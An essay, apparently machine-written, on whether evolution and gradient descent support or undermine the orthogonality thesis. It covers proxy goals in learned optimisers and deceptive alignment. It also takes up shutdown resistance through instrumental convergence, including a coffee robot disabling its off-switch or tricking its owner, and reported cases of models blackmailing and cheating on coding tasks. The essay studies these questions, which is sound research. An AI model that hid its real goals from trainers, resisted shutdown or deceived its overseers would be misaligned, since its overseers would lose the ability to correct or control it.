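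Suppose the prior probability of a constraint is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If there is a constraint, every intelligent lineage is certain to have fitness-serving drives. If there isn't, a lineage with goals that don't serve fitness might have survived natural selection long enough for biologists to notice it. Suppose the chance of that is 1% for each of five independent lineages. The chance that all five have fitness-serving drives is then 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so seeing the pairing in all five raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.26 and the probability of a constraint from 20% to 21%.

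All these figures are invented, so the table shows how the answer changes when they change. Each row starts from 20%.

| Independent lineages | Chance that each shows the coupling if there is no constraint | Chance that all of them do | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a constraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 1.7 | 30% |
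| 20 | 90% | 12% | 8.2 | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% | 32 | 89% |

The bottom row requires conditions that don't exist in our world. Imagine five colonies of crows whose keepers feed every bird, raise every chick by hand and breed only the best problem-solvers, regardless of their drives. Losing its appetite or its interest in mating wouldn't make a crow less likely to survive or breed, so mutations should gradually wear those drives away. Suppose that, if crows can be clever without these drives, each colony has an even chance of losing at least one of them over thousands of generations. If all five colonies became cleverer and kept every drive, we should strongly suspect that crows can't be clever without them.

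The fourth row supports the objection most. Someone who thinks odd goals would survive natural selection in one lineage out of ten, and who counts 20 independent origins of intelligence, should take the link between intelligence and drives seriously. Brains use a lot of energy, which is a good reason to think the true rate is lower than one in ten, but it doesn't establish the exact figure.

Evidence from individual animals slightly weakens the case for a constraint. If intelligence could not exist with odd goals, no individual should have them, but if selection removes such goals, they should keep appearing in individuals without spreading. The evidence is closer to the second pattern, since rams raised by goats kept courting goats for years. If such individuals are twice as likely without a constraint, the 21% in the top row falls to about 12%. This adjustment may favor the orthogonality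 thesis too much, because the rams still wanted mates and only the target was odd.

### Many origins, one filter

Apes, crows and octopuses became intelligent separately, but together they are no better evidence of a constraint than one of them would be. Independent repetition helps rule out a fluke, but the rival explanation is that in every lineage, natural selection removes animals that lack drives to survive and reproduce. We would therefore expect the same result each time. Similarly, if 20 countries use the same eye test for pilots, surveying pilots in all 20 tells us no more about short-sighted people than surveying them in one.

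The lineages also had drives before they had intelligence. Jellyfish feed and reproduce without being intelligent, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans presumably did too. As intelligence arose in each lineage, evolution therefore only had to keep the existing drives. To learn whether intelligence brings fitness-serving ends with it, we would want a lineage that became intelligent before it had drives. No such lineage exists, so the number of independent tests of that claim may be closer to zero than to three.

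Biologists face the same difficulty when they interpret convergence. According to *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, they routinely take it as a sign of adaptation to similar environments. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, suggest that it could also arise because a deep mathematical principle allows only certain solutions. They note that the brains of birds and mammals have evolved separately for 340 million years and differ greatly in structure, yet both groups learn by association, avoid predators and make decisions in similar ways. Either shared problems or a limit on how minds can work could explain these similarities.

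One way to tell a constraint from a contingency is to look for the same solution in something that natural selection didn't make. Solé and Seoane give an example from vision. Cells in the retina pick out edges, and later stages of the visual system combine edges into shapes. Artificial neural networks trained to recognise objects also process images in stages, and some of their units respond to pictures much as neurons in the human visual system do. Natural selection didn't shape these networks, so the similarity suggests that something about images themselves favours this method. The evidence is weakened by the fact that engineers borrowed the layered design from studies of the brain, but it is still much stronger than evidence from another animal with eyes would be.

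That is a convergence in how to see, and it doesn't show what a system that sees must want. Solé and Seoane themselves leave open whether engineers could build what the writer Kevin Kelly calls "artificial aliens", with minds unlike any that evolved.

### What the coupling is good evidence for

We can learn a lot from the coupling about the minds that natural selection produces, which is why Bostrom would not be surprised if evolved extraterrestrials cared about food and injury. Heylighen writes that organisms that failed to survive, grow and reproduce have been eliminated, so we may assume that the values of the rest aim at fitness. Selection therefore explains why the coupling has no known exceptions, even if intelligence does not need those values. Heylighen argues from the frame problem that it does need them, and that argument has to be judged without counting the coupling as evidence.

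The title of a forum post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, is therefore right about one version of the thesis, because the goals of evolved minds are not a random sample of all possible goals. The link between intelligence and drives is weaker evidence against the frequency reading, since simple animals share the broad goals of intelligent ones.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that selection could matter for machines too if they have to compete. If AI systems had to win resources to be copied, selection would act on them much as it has on crows. That would be a reason to expect few paperclip maximisers, but it would not make them impossible.

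Nature doesn't give defenders of orthogonality much support either. They have no example of a species whose intelligence serves an arbitrary goal, and the altered drives of laboratory animals were all versions of old ones. People who use contraception act against their reproductive fitness, but natural selection has had only a few generations to respond. Since the likelihood ratio is close to 1, the animal record should barely change anyone's confidence in a constraint, in either direction. Someone who finds Heylighen's argument from the frame problem convincing and starts with 70% confidence in a constraint should end at about 71%. The case for the possibility reading has to come from arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's, or from minds that did not evolve.

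### What would separate the two explanations

A single clear exception would refute a constraint. It would have to be a mind that could find good ways to achieve its goals in many kinds of situations, and that kept pursuing a final goal unrelated to fitness even when doing so brought it nothing else. A pocket calculator wouldn't count because it has too little skill, and a stamp collector who mainly wanted his friends' admiration wouldn't count because collecting stamps would not be his final goal.

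Supporting a constraint would take many failed attempts to produce skilled minds with unusual goals. A researcher could adapt Alberch's experiment by producing minds with as wide a range of goals as possible, keeping them running whether or not they looked after themselves, selecting only for skill, and recording the failures as well as the successes. If skill declined whenever goals were far from fitness, whatever the design, a constraint would be the best explanation. If skilled minds had all kinds of goals, selection would explain why such variety is missing in nature. She might also find that minds with unusual goals could be just as skilled but always took more effort to produce. That would be compatible with the claim that such minds are possible, but would refute the claim that they are no harder to produce.

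This would be very hard to do with animals. Breeders can change a guppy's brain in two generations, but nobody knows how to breed a guppy with an arbitrary drive, such as wanting to count grains of sand. Blount and colleagues describe experiments with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete while researchers control every condition. These are easier to manage, but they are far from intelligent, and as long as they compete to be copied, that competition acts as a filter on them too.

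Machines trained for skill are more promising test cases, though they may not be independent of evolution. Language models could pick up human wants from their training text, just as octopuses and crows inherited drives from simpler ancestors. A skilled machine with human-like drives would therefore be weak evidence for a constraint, because it might have copied them. A skilled machine with a goal that no human or animal has ever had would be strong evidence against a constraint.

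## Does gradient descent produce goals the way natural selection did?

We could learn more about orthogonality from studying one skilled machine with a strange goal than from studying another species of crow, so it matters how machines come to have goals. Engineers rarely write a goal into a modern AI system. Instead, they train a neural network by adjusting its many numbers, called weights, until it does well on some measure. Some writers expect this to work much as natural selection did. Selection favoured traits that helped organisms pass on their genes, and it produced people who want sweet food, sex and status but hardly ever care how common their genes are.

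Ripe fruit was a good source of energy for our ancestors, so those who liked sweet things left more children, who inherited the liking. The liking for sweetness is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that differs from what a selection process favours but promotes it under the conditions of selection.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce a measured error. A toy network might have one weight, by which it multiplies its input. If the weight starts at 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the network answers 2 and misses by 4. Squaring the miss gives an error of 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so raising the weight slightly will lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the answer becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. A large language model has billions of weights, and training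 adjusts them together over a huge number of steps. In reinforcement learning, engineers reward good results instead of supplying right answers, and training adjusts the weights to raise the reward.

Natural selection and gradient descent both respond to results, whatever the motive behind them. If one mouse avoids cats out of fear and another avoids them equally well because it dislikes their smell, both leave the same number of young. Likewise, a network's answer gets the same score however the network arrived at it.

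### Red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that training could produce a network with a goal of its own. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches among possible actions or plans for the ones that score best by some standard inside the system. A bottle cap was designed to keep water in, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. The training method is an optimiser. If the network it produces also works by searching, the network is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser", and no programmer wrote the standard it uses.

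In one example, engineers train an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get identical scores. In a new maze with a blue door and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that learned to seek red things will go past the door to the red objects. It still navigates mazes well, so the same skill can serve either goal.

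A cleaning robot could go wrong in a similar way if it learned the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor is the easiest place to find dust, so the robot cleans floors well. In a house with a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

Many trained systems would have no goal of this kind. A network can play perfect noughts and crosses by following a few rules, without searching at all. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to argue that searching becomes worthwhile when situations vary a lot. Suppose training can supply *P* units of optimisation, where each unit halves the range of possible behaviours. Some of these units can go into building a network that does *x* units of searching for itself in any situation, which takes *f*(*x*) units. Training spreads the rest over *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Each situation then gets

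(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

As an invented example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and building a network that does 10 units of searching in each situation uses 200 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 units if the network doesn't search, and 80 + 10 = 90 if it does. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 units without searching and 8 + 10 = 18 with it. Searching does better once there are more than 20 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable assumptions, but it may help to explain why plants manage with fixed responses while people plan.

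A learned optimiser may also pursue a proxy because the real objective is too hard to work with. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids it. Early humans also had no way of discovering DNA, so their genes would have had to encode the whole concept. Hunger is much easier to specify, because people can see and taste food.

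Hubinger and colleagues present the comparison with evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that a process can favour one thing and produce minds that pursue another. A single case can show that this happens, but not how often.

### Sweeteners and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. One of their examples is the artificial sweetener sucralose. Someone who watched our ancestors eating fruit might have guessed that their descendants would like energy-rich food, but it would have been much harder to guess that they would make and buy a sweetener that provides almost no energy.

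*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that evolution selects for reproduction, and that eating energy-rich food matters only as a means to it. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so sucralose may bring people closer to what selection favoured. The review also doubts that anyone is starving or failing to have children because of an unlimited appetite for sweetener.

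This seems right about fitness, but the example still shows that people pursue the proxy, sweetness, for its own sake, even if using sucralose does their fitness no harm. Sweetness used to lead to energy, and energy used to lead to children. Plentiful food had already weakened the link between energy and children, and sucralose breaks the link between sweetness and energy. A dieter who puts sucralose in her coffee wants the taste without the energy that made it useful to her ancestors.

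Contraception is a better example of a proxy that leads people away from fitness. People who use it still want sex, but they deliberately prevent the reproduction that made the desire spread. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that choosing not to have children may be a case of human goals departing from evolution's objective. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) adds that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does.

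Ecoffet and colleagues also think people have gained a lot from this gap. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people then used it to question their own desires and pursue justice, art and friendship. A society devoted to having as many descendants as possible would give up most of these as wasteful. But a developer who trains an AI system is in the position of natural selection, not of the people who benefited from the gap. If the system departs from what she rewarded, she may not like the result.

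By some measures, people haven't departed far from what natural selection favoured. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased our reproductive success. It adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of some that died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of elephants. There are now more than eight billion people, far more than there are of any other ape, which is a good answer to the claim that proxies must fail as soon as a species becomes intelligent. But we know of only one species that has built cities, and effective contraception has been widespread for less than a century. The success of our species also doesn't show that its members want to spread their genes.

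*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* questions whether we should compare human goals with fitness, which it treats as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. On that view, selection favoured particular traits, such as a desire for sex, and people still have them. The post concludes that, if the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what training selected them to do. This is a reasonable description of evolution, but it doesn't remove the engineer's problem. She could say that training had selected her maze agent to seek red things, and the agent would still ignore the blue door.

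Evolution also has no intentions that anyone could betray, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out. In the post's restatement of the argument, which doesn't rely on intentions, fitness is like the measure that engineers use in training, and humans don't try to maximise fitness, so AI systems won't try to maximise their training measure either. This version generalises from evolution to AI training, so its strength depends on how similar the two processes are.

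### Writing a genome or writing weights

The most common objection is that natural selection changed human minds only indirectly, while gradient descent changes the network itself. Selection changed genes, the genes built a brain that could learn, and the brain then learned most of what an adult knows.

| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in one brain | Weights |
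| What guides the change | Numbers of surviving descendants | Pleasure, pain and surprise | An error or reward that engineers define |
| How often it happens | Once a generation | Continually | At every training step |
| What it produces | A newborn that can learn | An adult's skills and wants | A trained system |

The human genome has about three billion letters, while a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genome can't specify them one by one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that the genome contains nothing an animal learns during its life. They conclude that selection could shape motives only coarsely, whereas gradient descent has fine control over every weight. On their account, selection is like training a program that then trains a network. It isn't surprising if the final network has quirks that are hard to predict from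 the outer process's objective, but this shows little about a network that engineers train directly. The difference they describe is real, though Barnett and his co-authors run an AI company, Mechanize, and so have an interest in the answer.

Steven Byrnes makes a related argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He compares the genome to the code that engineers write to set up training, the training run to a person's lifetime of learning, and the engineers to evolution. He expects engineers to design AGI's learning algorithm themselves, as inventors have usually done when borrowing from nature. The Wright brothers, for example, took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aeroplane themselves. He adds that learning algorithms suit human design because they run slowly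 but rest on a few simple principles. By contrast, a program can recognise a truck in a photograph quickly, but nobody could write out all the rules for doing so, so engineers leave that to training.

Part of this objection depends on what engineers will build, since Byrnes expects AGI to keep changing itself as it works, as a person does. Current language models are closer to the case he thinks unlikely, because gradient descent determines most of their internal workings, their makers can explain only some of those workings, and a finished model can answer questions without further training. If AGI develops from systems like these, Byrnes's argument is much weaker, although Barnett and colleagues' point about direct control still applies.

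Even so, engineers can control a network's weights without controlling its goals. An engineer can change any weight in the maze agent, but she may not know which weights make it seek red things, and its perfect scores give her no reason to look. Hubinger and colleagues knew that deep learning sets weights directly and still expected proxy goals, because training selects networks by what they do. Byrnes expects very difficult problems with the goals of AI systems whichever way engineers build them.

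The objection is stronger for goals that a network already has concepts for. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, suggests that reward works by strengthening the thoughts that led to it. If so, our ancestors could never have come to value genetic fitness, because they never thought about it. By contrast, developers train a language model on a great deal of text about honesty before they start rewarding it for honest answers.

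Understanding a goal doesn't guarantee having it. *Orthogonality*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a machine that could get top marks in an ethics exam and still care only about making tiny titanium cubes. Similarly, biologists know what genetic fitness is and still use contraception. But nothing in a biologist's upbringing rewarded her for thinking about the spread of her genes, while developers can reward a model for acting on an idea it already has. The comparison with evolution therefore probably overstates how hard it is to train a machine to pursue a goal it already understands.

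### A lifetime of learning

If natural selection is a poor comparison for gradient descent, learning within a lifetime might be a better one. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation carry out billions of steps of learning, but when they die, only a slight change in the mix of inherited traits carries over. Pope is arguing against a prediction about ability, that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he explains the human leap by culture, which let people pass on part of what they had learned. Training doesn't discard its results at the end of each generation, so in his view an AI system has no such barrier.

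The same contrast matters for goals. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. She will very probably come to think so too. In that sense, they argue, people do get what they train for.

The lambs that Kendrick's team gave to goats to raise fit this view well. Their genes came from ancestors that mated with sheep, but the males grew up to court goats. Someone could have predicted this from knowing which species raised them, but not from their evolutionary history alone.

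But the child's upbringing works partly because of what she inherited. Children want approval and copy the people around them, and a society can use both tendencies to teach them almost anything. A network starts training without these tendencies, so it may not respond to training as a child does to upbringing. Children also don't always learn the lesson their parents intended. A boy whose parents praise him for good marks may come to love learning, or praise, or outdoing his sister.

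Lifetime learning also leaves a gap between what the brain rewards and what the person wants. Pleasure strengthens the habits that lead to it, but most parents would refuse a life of bliss if it meant the death of their child. They love the child itself, even though pleasure helped teach them to. This gap is much less worrying than the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because the resulting want is at least recognisable from the experiences that produced it. Similarly, the engineers didn't intend their agent to seek red things, but anyone who inspected the training mazes could have listed that goal as a possibility.

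### Learning from human writing

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and only later to behave as developers would like. None of our ancestors learned from another species' writing. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think these models have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues quote the pair's evidence, which includes a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They reply that people also blackmail and cheat, and that Hitler was human. They think these cases are rare and fit human drives better than alien ones.

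Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this argument could discredit any evidence. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we assume she is being kind unless we have a specific reason to suspect otherwise.

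The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, since we trust the colleague partly because she is human and we know a good deal about why humans bring biscuits. We have far less experience of language models. But if imitation makes friendly behaviour weak evidence of friendliness, it also makes human-like misbehaviour weak evidence of alien drives, just as a novelist can write convincing dialogue for a saint or a murderer without being either.

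Training on human text might give a model human-like motives. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives". A network that learned this could then use it to make its own choices. If so, some of its goals might resemble ours, as Heylighen expects, but it would not necessarily pick up the motives its developers hoped for. Experiments on trained models are a better way to find out whether this happens than any analogy.

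### Testing and retraining

Humans evolved without any test of how they would behave once they had contraceptives. But an engineer can put a blue door in a maze, see her agent walk past it, add more blue doors and train it again. Selective breeding may therefore be closer to training an AI than natural selection is, since a breeder also has a result in mind and can inspect what she gets. Belyaev's team bred foxes for tameness and succeeded, but the foxes may also have become better at following a pointing hand, which the team had not selected for.

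Barnett and colleagues believe this kind of correction has already worked. They argue that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them, much as manufacturers made cars and planes safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers will lose this option once an AI system is powerful enough to resist them, so anything they have learned from weaker systems must then work the first time on a stronger one.

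Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between weak and powerful is so sharp. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, when people can still correct them. That is a good reason to expect warnings, but the warnings may not cover every fault. A goal that affects behavior only when nobody can stop the system may have no visible effect in the middle stage. It would also be hard to simulate that situation convincingly, since a capable system might notice that it was being tested.

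Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse problem, which they call deceptive alignment. A learned optimiser might understand what its developers are rewarding and pursue it only to get through training with its real goal intact. Retraining would not reveal or correct the fault, because the system would pass every test it recognised. This problem did not arise in human evolution, because prehistoric people did not know that selection was acting on them. So not every difference between evolution and training makes training safer.

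### How large a gap?

Few people in this exchange claim that a trained system will want exactly what its training rewarded. They disagree mainly about how large the gap will be and whether developers can close it in time. In a comment on *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and describes a view on which the chance of an AI takeover is anywhere from 1% to 40%. He doesn't see how anyone can be confident that all the work researchers could do in the meantime will fall short. One commenter replied that nobody can test AI systems in the environments that matter.

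Evolution can't settle this, because the size of the gap depends on the training and on what happens afterwards. The agent that seeks red things behaves perfectly as long as every door is red and nothing else is. People's taste for sugar did little harm until sugar became cheap. To predict how badly a proxy will fail, we would need to know how well training separated the proxy from the real objective, and how different the new conditions are. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two sides of the debate, objects that engineers routinely train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. That is true of many systems in conditions close to their training, where the analogy also predicts good results.

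Evolution is also a poor guide to which goals will appear. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare the problem to predicting ice cream or the peacock's tail, but they also call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an advanced AI's preferences will match ours. The second claim doesn't follow from unpredictability alone. Almost every possible string of letters is nonsense, but a typist who is trying to write English produces mostly English, with some mistakes. The two sides disagree about how much training resembles the typist, and natural selection can't settle that because it wasn't aiming at any particular result.

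Neither side's view supports the objection from animals. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a machine's goals depend on accidents of its training, and a brilliant system could have bizarre goals. If Barnett and colleagues are right, its goals depend on what developers put into the training, and a developer who wanted a paperclip maximiser could presumably train towards one. Intelligence itself doesn't supply the goals in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares add in their supplement that every training method makes some preferences easier to instil than others, which they treat as separate from the orthogonality thesis. A method that rarely produced paperclip maximisers would filter out some possible goals, as natural selection does among crows, without showing that intelligent systems can't have them.

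## Would AI systems that never evolved lack evolved drives?

If a machine's goals come from its training rather than its intelligence, a highly intelligent machine might lack the drives that every animal has. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador find this reassuring. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they describe intelligence as an adaptation that helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. On this view, intelligence doesn't make an animal want to dominate others, any more than horns do. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have offspring. Machines haven't gone through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that they have no survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals we choose.

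LeCun and Zador suggest we might not link intelligence with dominance if we had evolved from orangutans or elephants. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. They take this as a sign that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

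The comparison is good evidence that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate others. It doesn't show the same about wanting to survive, because a female elephant eats and avoids danger just as a male does. On survival, LeCun and Zador have to rely on their claim that intelligence doesn't supply goals, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. That thesis is less comforting than they suggest, because it allows an intelligent system to have a harmful goal, including one that nobody meant to give it.

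The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar case in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (2026). In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills astronauts to avoid being disconnected, and Boudry thinks the story projects our own evolved fears onto a machine. He can even imagine an intelligence that understands things but wants nothing. He quotes Steven Pinker's joke that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming a ruthless conquistador: women. But Boudry admits in a footnote that women still want to survive and would resist anyone who tried to change their goals. So women, like the elephants, show that intelligence doesn't require a hunger for power, but they don't show that it can exist without a wish to live.

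Today's AI systems also have an indirect link to evolution, because language models learn from the writing of people, who did evolve. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models controlled agents without any instructions about how to behave. When the agents had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9–14% of their actions, even under moderate pressure. When all of them survived but had to compete for mates, the attacks stopped. The agents had no history of fighting for food but acted as if they did, and the paper compares the models' training data to "genetic memory".

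### Staying alive to fetch the coffee

A machine without a survival instinct might still have a reason to survive. Boudry quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off and it has a spare battery, as Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence predicts. Similarly, a gardener can kill slugs to protect her lettuces without having an instinct against them.

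A robot that avoids being switched off only so that it can deliver coffee wouldn't have a drive in the animal sense. It might let someone scrap it once it had delivered the coffee, or earlier if a better robot could take over, whereas an old elephant still fears predators after her last calf has grown up. But this difference is little help to someone who needs to switch the robot off before it has finished.

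Boudry thinks the argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In a loose sense, a chess program wants to win, but no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. Its goal covers a single game, or even a single move. He recommends that engineers give all AI systems limited goals that apply only while the system is running and that new instructions always override. They could also add a rule that resisting shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero.

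The chess example is weaker than it looks because the program has information only about the board, and none of its moves can affect the power cable. An AI assistant that reads its owner's email and runs programs on her computer may have information about who can switch it off and ways to stop them.

Limited goals could help, but much depends on the limits. Suppose a robot gets 1 point if it delivers coffee by nine o'clock, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can expect 0.9 points if it does nothing about this, and 1 point if it disables the switch first. The deadline removes this reason to disable the switch only after nine. Boudry's rule works better, because disabling the switch then earns nothing. But a robot that tricks its owner into leaving the house, so that nobody can press the switch, can also expect 1 point. The rule prevents this only if the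 engineers thought to count it as resistance.

Even a perfect reward rule might not become the machine's goal. Engineers rewarded a maze agent for reaching doors, but it learned to seek red things. Stephen Omohundro predicts that AI systems will strongly tend to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". He and Boudry therefore agree that engineers could in principle build a machine that accepts being switched off, but it is harder to do so reliably. Boudry is right that it would be foolish to design a machine that resists its makers, but a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee would resist even if nobody designed it to, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

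### Natural selection without bodies

A second reply to LeCun and Zador is that machines may yet go through natural selection. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines evolving until they ruled the world. Hendrycks (2023) makes a more careful case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together enough for natural selection, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems can meet these conditions because none mentions genes or bodies.

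| Lewontin's condition | Among mice | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals differ | Some mice are warier than others | Companies use different models, with different goals and limits |
| The differences affect survival and reproduction | Wary mice escape cats and have more young | Companies keep and copy the systems that work best and drop the others |
| Offspring resemble their parents | Wary mice tend to have wary young | New systems reuse the code, methods and instructions of successful ones |

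Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents the same task but different limits. One tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent will usually do as well as the first and sometimes better because it has more options. To use invented numbers, suppose 1% of agents have the weaker limit and their numbers grow 10% faster each month. After four years, they will make up about half of all agents, even if nobody wanted a dishonest agent.

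Hendrycks expects this kind of selection to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid deactivation, traits he calls "selfish". He also thinks this could happen quickly, because the speed depends on the number of generations, and several generations of AI systems could pass in a few minutes.

But a system can be selfish in this sense without having any drives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. This is selfish because it reduces human control, whether or not the AI wants anything. Dandelions likewise spread across a lawn without wanting to. Even if Hendrycks is right about which systems will spread, they may have nothing like an animal's urge to survive.

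### Dogs, wolves and feral cats

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think those conditions are too easy to meet. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small changes accumulate over many generations, offspring inherit their traits only from their parents, and individuals succeed because of their own features. Other cases meet only some of these standards, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves without changing.

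AI development is very different from the clearest cases of natural selection. Engineers take ideas from rival companies' products, so a new system may inherit from many lineages at once. They also make large changes instead of small ones and have some idea of what a change will do. Most importantly, people decide which systems to develop and release, and when Boudry and Friederich wrote, GPT-4 was not competing in the wild to produce GPT-5.

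They therefore think domestication is a better model than evolution in the wild. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding, and the dogs became gentle. This meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as wolves competing for prey does, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Customers and courts could do the selecting between the two kinds of AI agent. If they punished lawbreaking so reliably that the agents with the weaker limit became 10% less common each month relative to the others, those agents would fall from 1% of the total to about one in 16,000 after four years.

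Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection. Their criticism seems right, so we can't predict from Lewontin's conditions alone which traits will spread. But domestication guarantees only that animals have the traits their breeders want. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill.

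Competition between companies could also push breeders towards traits that none of them would choose. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich think regulation and customers' preferences could make AI safer in a similar way. However, customers and regulators can respond to plane crashes because they hear about them, and Hendrycks's agent does well because it doesn't get caught.

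They grant that AI is harder to control than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works inside. But they point out that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. Crops sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but breeders could still select for the traits they wanted. That comparison works only for faults that people notice. A poisonous potato makes people ill, but an AI system that understands how people are judging it might hide its faults.

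Boudry and Friederich call the idea that a system might hide selfish motives close to circular, since it would do so only if it already had some. But those motives could arise by accident in training, as Hubinger and colleagues feared, and selection could then preserve them. Boudry and Friederich answer that this wouldn't be Darwinian unless the selfishness built up over many generations. They may be right not to call it Darwinian, but LeCun and Zador's reassurance would still fail.

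Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could take over if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied and competed for computing power and money. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its breeding. These AI systems would be more like feral animals, which have escaped human control and breed freely. Boudry and Friederich expect such systems to resist being switched off, and Boudry thinks governments should probably ban AI systems that can replicate themselves. But escaping human control wouldn't necessarily lead to animal-like drives, because a system intelligent enough to redesign itself might plan its successors instead of leaving them to chance.

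This argument continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. According to the abstract in The Living Library, the paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They consider ecosystem scenarios a serious threat. Boudry agreed about the threat but thought they had overstated how close it is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable measures against serious harm.

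The two sides also see the exchange of traits between lineages differently. Boudry and Friederich think it makes AI development less Darwinian. According to Stuff, *Evolvable AI* suggests that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to survive and copy itself, then find the code for them and add it. This might not be natural selection in the strictest sense, but it would be much faster than waiting for a lucky mutation, so the model could acquire the traits that worry Hendrycks sooner than an animal could.

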